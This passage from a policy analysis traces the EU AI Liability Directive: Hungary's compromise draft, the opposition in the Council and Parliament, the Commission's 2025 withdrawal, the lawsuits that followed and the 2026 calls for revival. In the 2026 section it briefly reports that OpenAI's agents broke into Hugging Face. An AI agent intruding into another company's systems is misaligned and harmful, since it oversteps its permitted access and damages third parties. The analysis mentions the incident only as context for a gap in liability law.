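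Latvia and Denmark both cited Hacker's EPRS study, which was published a week before Hungary sent its questions. Latvia used it to support strict liability, while Denmark cited its proposal to cover all software as a reason to be careful about widening the directive.

### Hungary's shorter Article 4

Hungary tried to save the proposal by simplifying it. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency discussion paper on the AI Liability Directive proposal* (25 October 2024) contained a new draft of Article 4 with most of the conditions crossed out.

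Under the Commission's version, the rejected job applicant had to prove that the vendor had broken one of a short list of AI Act duties and that this was reasonably likely to have influenced her score. Hungary deleted the list, the "reasonably likely" test, and the requirement that the fault breach a duty directly intended to prevent that kind of damage. The applicant would still have had to establish fault.

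Hungary also removed the distinction between high-risk and other AI. If the applicant's employer had used an ordinary chatbot to sort applications, she would not have had to persuade a judge that causation was "excessively difficult" to prove. A vendor also could not have escaped the presumption by arguing that she had enough evidence of her own. The Netherlands had asked for both deletions. Hungary also adopted a Dutch suggestion to let each country decide whether the presumption should apply to private individuals using AI outside work.

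This was a large change in favour of claimants, but smaller than some coverage suggested. The court would still have presumed only the link between the fault and the AI's output, whereas *Low bar for causal link in AI-related damage claims on the table* (Bertuzzi, 2024), an article for the news service MLex, describes a presumed link between the fault and the damage. Hungary dropped the separate condition about damage from Article 4, but noted that the claimant would still have to prove that the output caused the damage. The applicant would still have had to show that she lost something because of her low score, and the Dutch parents would still not have known whether to blame the software or the steering.

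Hungary asked questions about Article 3 instead of offering a draft. It asked whether governments accepted the help for people who had not yet sued, which goes beyond the PLD, and whether they would prefer to copy the PLD's wording on disclosure and trade secrets. It also asked whether the AI Act's public database of high-risk systems would be enough to identify the liable company. France had pointed to that database in its comments, although a victim could use it only to find out which company to contact, not to learn what went wrong.

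Hungary's new draft addressed the complaint about complexity very well, but it did less to satisfy governments that saw no need for the law. Denmark had asked for a directive limited to high-risk AI, but the draft treated all AI alike. France had objected that even the Commission's Article 4 would shift the burden of proving causation to the defendant, and the new draft would have shifted it more often.

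### The meeting of 11 November 2024

National officials discussed the paper in Brussels on 11 November. The Council of the European Union's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2024) lists the item as an "exchange of views", so the officials were not there to adopt a position.

Bertuzzi (2024) reports in *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* that a large share of member states saw no added value in the proposal. Some asked whether it would be better to wait until overlapping laws applied. France, Italy and Denmark were "particularly vocal in trying to kill the file".

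That is harsher than what Italy and Denmark had written a few weeks earlier, when Italy was willing to keep the presumption under certain conditions and Denmark asked for a narrower scope. Perhaps Hungary's broader draft hardened their views, or perhaps their officials were franker in the meeting than in writing. Bertuzzi's article is a journalist's account of a closed meeting, so it is weaker evidence of any single country's position than the written comments. But it matches them on the main point, that many governments questioned the need for the directive.

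France, Italy and Denmark could not have blocked the AILD alone. The Council would have decided by qualified majority, and blocking a proposal takes at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population. Those three have about 30%. Sweden and Finland would have brought them close to the threshold, so a large undecided country such as Germany could have decided the outcome. The Council never held a vote that would have shown whether the opponents could block the proposal.

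Poland took over the Council presidency in January 2025 and wanted to continue work on the directive. *Timetable for AI liability directive coming into focus* (Stieffatre) lists this among Poland's priorities. The previous presidency, Hungary, had scheduled meetings and written compromises without winning over the main opponents. *Timeline of EU's AI Liability Directive takes shape* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes the directive as still "languishing" in the Council because of a coalition led by France.

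### Voss starts again in Parliament

Parliament was moving the proposal forward, at least in its JURI committee. The committee discussed the AILD on 5 December 2024, and its members disagreed about whether Europe needed common rules. Sasdelli reports that the Commission's representative wanted quick progress, though the Commission announced the withdrawal ten weeks later. Voss said there were still gaps to close.

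Some of the resistance came from Voss's own party, the EPP. Two of its members, Andreas Schwab of Germany and Arba Kokalari of Sweden, asked the Commission in a written question whether it would reassess the directive with competitiveness in mind. They also asked how it would protect small companies and start-ups and avoid overregulating a fast-growing industry, according to Vixio's *MEPs Challenge Commission On AI Overregulation* (2024). The EPP is the largest group in Parliament. Voss could probably count on much of the left, but he would have had trouble winning a plenary vote if most of his own group opposed him.

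On 21 January 2025 his assistant, Kai Zenner, published a timetable:

- **3 February to 17 March 2025:** first public consultation
- **4 June:** draft report, with a debate in JURI later that month
- **July:** deadline for amendments
- **October:** final consultation
- **January 2026:** vote in JURI
- **February 2026:** vote in plenary

The February 2026 vote would only have given Parliament a position, although Bertuzzi and Covington's Louise Freeman both describe the plan as one to adopt the directive by then. The AILD would still have needed the Council's agreement, and the Council had no negotiating position.

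JURI held a hearing on 30 January that included a presentation of the EPRS study, and Voss opened his consultation four days later. In *EU lawmaker canvasses business to weigh scope AI liability rules*, Kroet (2025) reports that Voss asked whether AI posed legal challenges that existing law did not cover and whether liability rules harmed innovation. He also asked whether to turn the directive into a regulation, the form he had proposed in 2020.

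That last question included a warning that under the proposed directive companies would face "27 very different liability regimes", with high legal costs, particularly for small firms. This wording was likely to attract support for a regulation. The questionnaire also shows that Voss was still deciding what kind of law he wanted. The Commission announced the withdrawal eight days after the consultation opened and five weeks before it was due to close.

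### IMCO asks for rejection

IMCO advised JURI, which could ignore its opinion. IMCO's rapporteur was Kosma Złotowski, a Polish member of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR). On 28 January 2025, two weeks before the Commission's announcement, he told the committee that his draft opinion would reject the text. He wanted to see the full effect of the PLD before adding another law.

Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity among MEPs* describes a debate in which MEPs split mostly between right and left. Jorge Martín Frías of the far-right Patriots for Europe blamed regulation for Europe's weakness in innovation. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal from the Renew group, called the directive "profoundly unnecessary and even problematic". The Social Democrats and the radical left supported it because it would strengthen consumers' rights.

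Hahn added that many stakeholders said nobody knew of a case that current law did not cover. This is true in a sense, but a law that covers a case may not help a claimant who can't prove their claim. However, supporters had hardly any real cases to offer in reply.

At the debate, Voss defended common rules as a way to replace 27 different ones. He also told the committee that "we will consider dropping it" if the text turned out to have no benefit for companies, consumers and governments. He may have been trying to sound reasonable to a hostile committee. Even so, Parliament's main advocate for the directive had said publicly that it might be dropped before the Commission decided to withdraw it.

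IMCO continued work on its opinion after the Commission's announcement. Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”* reports that the committee adopted the opinion on 20 May by 32 votes to 15 and called on JURI to propose rejection. According to Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, the EPP, Renew, the Patriots and Złotowski's ECR already supported rejection in February. Sasdelli dates a "committee opinion" to 24 February, but the committee did not adopt one until May.

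Parliament's Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee argued in its opinion that the AI Act and the PLD made the AILD redundant. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion recommending rejection* lists the committee's other grounds: the Commission had no market data and relied on hypothetical scenarios, some definitions and procedures remained unclear, and the law could discourage innovation, burden national courts and encourage predatory lawsuits.

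The criticism of the Commission's evidence is the strongest of these objections. Calling the proposal "redundant" goes too far, because there are losses that neither law compensates. The January debate came early enough to influence the Commission's decision, and it showed that Voss would face organised opposition in Parliament as well as in the Council. The May vote came too late to affect the decision.

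Voss apparently never published his draft report. The chronology by Parliament's Members' Research Service, updated after the formal withdrawal in October 2025, still gives 4 June as his target and lists IMCO's opinion but no JURI draft. By the spring, he and the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei were instead asking the Commission for an updated proposal, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive*.

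## The withdrawal, the reasons given for it and the reactions

The Commission adopted its 2025 work programme on 11 February 2025 and presented it to Parliament the next day. Annex IV listed the AILD among the proposals it planned to withdraw. According to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, the Commission's reason was "no foreseeable agreement". The Commission added that it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose another type of approach.

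The Commission had only stated an intention to withdraw the directive when many headlines announced that the EU had scrapped it. A Commission factsheet reproduced in RICS's *CWP 2025 explained* calls the annex a "List of intended withdrawals". The Commission planned to complete the withdrawal within six months, and Parliament could keep working in the meantime.

Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the programme, told reporters that the listed proposals were "stuck sometimes for many years" and that he seriously doubted they would progress in 2025. Kroet's *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* reports that he also called the list an invitation to debate. The Commission might keep a proposal if Parliament and the Council committed to extensive work on it over the next year.

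"Many years" fits most of the list better than it fits the AILD. The final list, in the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), has 31 entries, and only four are newer than the AILD. One tax proposal dates from 2011. The AILD was less than two and a half years old, and Parliament and the Council had spent much of that time waiting for the AI Act. But the Council's talks had gone badly once they resumed, so Šefčovič had good reason to doubt that they would go better in 2025.

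### What officials said

Officials gave two main reasons for the withdrawal, deadlock and simplification. The annex mentions only deadlock. On 18 February Ioana Mazilescu, a deputy head of unit in the Commission's justice department, gave IMCO a similar explanation. According to Sasdelli, she cited the difficulties associated with the file. The governments' written comments support this explanation.

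Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, emphasised simplification. She told the Financial Times that the EU was dropping the proposal to boost competitiveness by cutting bureaucracy, according to Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*. She defended the decision before JURI on 9 April. Kroet, in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*, reports two arguments:

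- The AILD would not have created uniform rules, because "member states implement the rules in different ways" under a directive. Virkkunen preferred regulations.
- The EU should fully implement the AI Act and simplify its existing digital rules before proposing new ones.

The first argument is correct, but it supports replacing the AILD with a stronger law, as Hacker had recommended. The second supports having no new liability law for now. The Commission itself had chosen a directive in 2022. Agence Europe's headline, *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism from Committee on Legal Affairs*, gives a less flattering view of her appearance.

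Deadlock and simplification are compatible reasons for the withdrawal, since a Commission that wants fewer rules will naturally start with a proposal that governments don't want. But deadlock alone does not explain the timing, because a Commission representative had asked JURI for quick progress only ten weeks before the announcement. LexisNexis' *EU to withdraw AI Liability Directive unless Parliament and Council commit* (2025) says that the AILD joined the withdrawal list at the "eleventh hour", after pressure from Virkkunen. Nannini (2025), in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, adds that Michael McGrath, the commissioner formally in charge of the proposal, publicly defended it on the day his colleagues decided to withdraw it.

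Both accounts of this internal decision are second-hand. If they are right, the justice commissioner had not given up on the AILD, and Virkkunen's simplification drive determined when it was withdrawn.

### What others inferred

Supporters of the directive in Parliament mostly blamed the tech industry, according to Sasdelli. Industry representatives opposed the law, arguing that the revised PLD already covered the problem, and Svenja Hahn told IMCO in January that many stakeholders wanted the proposal withdrawn, as reported in Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. This doesn't show that those stakeholders persuaded the Commission, which also had to consider objections from governments and much of Parliament.

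The suspicion of American pressure rests mainly on timing. On 11 February, the day the Commission adopted the work programme, US Vice President JD Vance criticised "excessive regulation" at the AI Action Summit in Paris and called for international rules that foster AI technology "rather than strangle it", as eWeek reports. Nannini thinks the timing suggests a deliberate shift in EU policy towards American priorities. According to Verfassungsblog, US opposition "may have influenced" the decision, but the directive's prospects were already poor.

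Verfassungsblog's version is easier to defend. A speech could hardly have caused the Commission to adopt a long list of withdrawals on the same day, although American officials may have made the same demands earlier in private. French objections to the AILD also went back to at least May 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. Virkkunen denied that the Commission had acted under US pressure. Her denial proves little by itself, but no published document contradicts it.

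### The reactions and their reasons

Axel Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake". He told Kroet that it would bring legal uncertainty and "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech". He expected 27 national legal systems to stifle European start-ups and smaller firms. He also pointed out that the AILD, unlike the AI Act, would apply only once an AI system had caused harm.

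Voss's phrase "Wild West" is an exaggeration, because the PLD and national fault-based law still apply. His argument about 27 legal systems also had a problem, because a few days earlier his own consultation had included a warning that companies would face 27 different regimes under the proposed directive. Voss and Virkkunen therefore agreed that the directive had this weakness, but he wanted to fix it and she used it to justify the withdrawal.

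Writing on Verfassungsblog, Frattone makes a better case for the directive and concludes that its withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses. The directive would have left most of the underlying law unchanged, so companies would still have needed experts on each country's law.

Nannini reports that Voss's criticism disappeared from LinkedIn within 24 hours, and assumes that leaders of his party, the EPP, had put pressure on him. If they did, it had little effect, since he and Brando Benifei still asked the Commission, in their letter of 7 April, to put an updated liability proposal in its next package of digital simplification laws. They reminded it that negotiators had removed important safeguards from the AI Act because the AILD was supposed to cover them. This is one of the stronger complaints about the withdrawal, since those who gave up the safeguards lost what they had been promised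 in return.

Benifei had already criticised the decision in February. He argued that common rules would have given companies a level playing field and consumers clarity when AI harmed them. He also said pressure came "from global allies" as well as from industry. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said the proposal was meant to protect people and small firms, not "to bully companies". Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky told JURI that he was "very puzzled" by the reasons for the withdrawal and that the Commission should have consulted Parliament and the Council. In *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (2025), Lagodinsky supported cutting red tape but doubted that dropping the directive would achieve it.

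Outside Parliament, civil society and consumer groups wrote to Virkkunen in the week of the JURI hearing to ask for new AI liability rules to fill "legal gaps". The think tank CEPS wanted a regulation instead of the directive. Its paper *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025) argues that the withdrawal removed potential protection for victims and denied businesses legal certainty. Voss's adviser Kai Zenner told the law firm Simmons & Simmons in June that a liability law would not require companies to redesign their products. He said they would probably need insurance, but cited a Commission figure that 85% of products and services sold in the internal market were already insured.

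The members who welcomed the withdrawal mostly thought existing law was enough, or that it was too early to tell. Hahn said that product liability and national tort law, the law on compensation for wrongful harm, gave consumers enough ways to claim. Diego Solier, a Spanish member of the ECR, also backed the Commission. Andreas Schwab of the EPP wanted to concentrate on the AI Act and look at liability again "in two years from now". His position is more reasonable than Hahn's because it allows that people harmed by AI may need more help.

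### What IMCO decided on 18 February

A week after the announcement, IMCO appeared to oppose the withdrawal. Kroet reports in *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules* that the committee "voted" to keep working on the rules. But the article attributes the plan to the coordinators, the members who manage a committee's business for each political group, and cites an unnamed source in Parliament.

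The decision therefore seems to have been about continuing work, and the headline is misleading about what most members wanted. The EPP, Renew and the Patriots favoured rejection, which the committee recommended in May. Nannini gives May as the date of the vote to continue, which makes it look as if IMCO defended the proposal in the same month it recommended rejection.

### The formal withdrawal and the lawsuit over documents

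The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published it in the Official Journal on 6 October. The Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025) informed governments a week later.

The published notice refers back to Annex IV for its reasons. The written justification was therefore still "no foreseeable agreement", eight months after the announcement and despite the questions from MEPs. This was probably enough legally, given how little the Court of Justice had required in 2015, but it explained little about how the Commission had reached its decision.

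Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat, sent the Commission several requests for internal documents on the withdrawal of the AILD and of a regulation on patents. Agence Europe's *Tiemo Wölken takes European Commission to court over withdrawal of ‘AILD’ Directive* reports that on 22 July he announced he was suing the Commission for lack of transparency. According to Euronews (2025), he pointed out that the withdrawal followed a meeting in Paris between Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Vance.

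He was asking the court only to make the Commission release documents, not to restore the directive. The documents might show whether American officials or lobbyists had influenced the decision, and who added the AILD to the list. However, Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit challenging European Commission's withdrawal of proposal for regulation* describes a case about documents on the patents regulation, so winning it might reveal nothing about AI liability. The case, T-662/25, was filed at the EU's General Court on 26 September 2025 and is listed there as still pending in late November 2025.

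### Why Parliament sued over patents but not over AI liability

The same list of withdrawals included the patents regulation, which dealt with standard-essential patents. These cover technology that a company must use to comply with a standard such as 5G or Wi-Fi. The Commission wanted to make licensing these patents more transparent and reduce lawsuits about their price. Parliament took the Commission to court over this withdrawal, but not over the AILD.

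| | AI Liability Directive | Patents regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's position before the withdrawal | None | Adopted in February 2024 by 454 votes to 83 |
| Governments | Many questioned the need for it | Nine, including Germany, France and Italy, asked in May 2025 to continue discussions |
| JURI's recommendation on suing | Against, on 3 December 2025 | In favour, on 4 November 2025 |
| Parliament's lawsuit | None | C-727/25, brought on 14 November 2025 |

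The first two rows, which come from the Council's records on the AILD and the European Parliament's *Standard essential patents (SEP) regulation*, explain much of the difference. On patents, Parliament could tell the court that the Commission had overridden a position Parliament had already adopted, and that several governments still wanted to negotiate. It could not have made either argument about the AILD. France and Italy, which wanted to keep discussing patents, were among the AILD's main opponents.

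Even so, the patents lawsuit was controversial. On 25 November Parliament's plenary voted 334 to 294, with 11 abstentions, to maintain the action. HowTheyVote.eu's *Decision to maintain the action before the Court of Justice* shows that 129 EPP members voted against and 30 in favour. In the Court of Justice of the EU's *Action brought on 14 November 2025* (2026), Parliament's first argument is that the Commission exceeded its powers and upset the balance between the institutions. In *CJEU publishes European Parliament’s suit against European Commission’s decision* (2026), ip fray expected no ruling before 2027.

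JURI considered the AILD eight days after the plenary vote, shortly before the two-month deadline for a challenge. It voted 20 to 2, with one abstention, to recommend against suing (European Parliament, *Minutes*, 2025). *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) attributes the result to solid opposition from the centre-right and to progressive members who gave up the AILD to avoid harming the patents case.

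The numbers fit that account. JURI voted behind closed doors and recorded no names, but eight members from the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left took part in other votes at the same meeting. If the same people voted on the AILD, at least five of the eight supported the recommendation not to sue. So the vote does not show that 20 members approved of the withdrawal. Many probably thought Parliament would lose and that a bad ruling on the AILD could weaken its stronger case.

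### The calls for revival in 2026

The debate returned in the autumn of 2026 because of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer, and the Commission was looking into incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Voss, Benifei and van Sparrentak saw gaps in the law that left people and businesses without full protection when large AI companies ran experiments that could hurt them (Jahangir, 2026). Virkkunen maintained at a summit in Dublin that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents.

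These incidents expose a gap, because a hacked company cannot claim under the PLD and would have to rely mainly on national law. But the proposed AILD would have helped the company only a little, since a general-purpose agent is not normally a high-risk system.

Members argued about the withdrawal again on 22 October 2026, when Parliament debated global AI governance. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, called it "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Van Sparrentak wanted to go further than the 2022 text, with a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. She argued that if a phone charger explodes, people hold the manufacturer liable and don't call it innovative. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that she also told the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please"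 Trump. Voss proposed an international inspection system, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would include liability requirements.

Arba Kokalari, the Swedish EPP member who had questioned the AILD in 2024, opposed any new regulation. She said the Greens and Socialists were living on "a completely different planet" and argued that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the global rules. She also said the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules. But the Act does not settle the question of compensation, as Benifei had pointed out in an interview shortly before the debate.

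Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, answered for the Commission. He said that the Commission had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council" (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Parliament and the Council had not agreed, and the Commission did not expect them to soon. He added that the AI Act and the PLD already cover certain aspects of liability.

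Síkela was not responsible for the AILD, but his account matches both Annex IV and the governments' written comments. It leaves out that Parliament and the Council had never started negotiating. He also blamed the Council for a decision that Virkkunen had defended to JURI as good policy.
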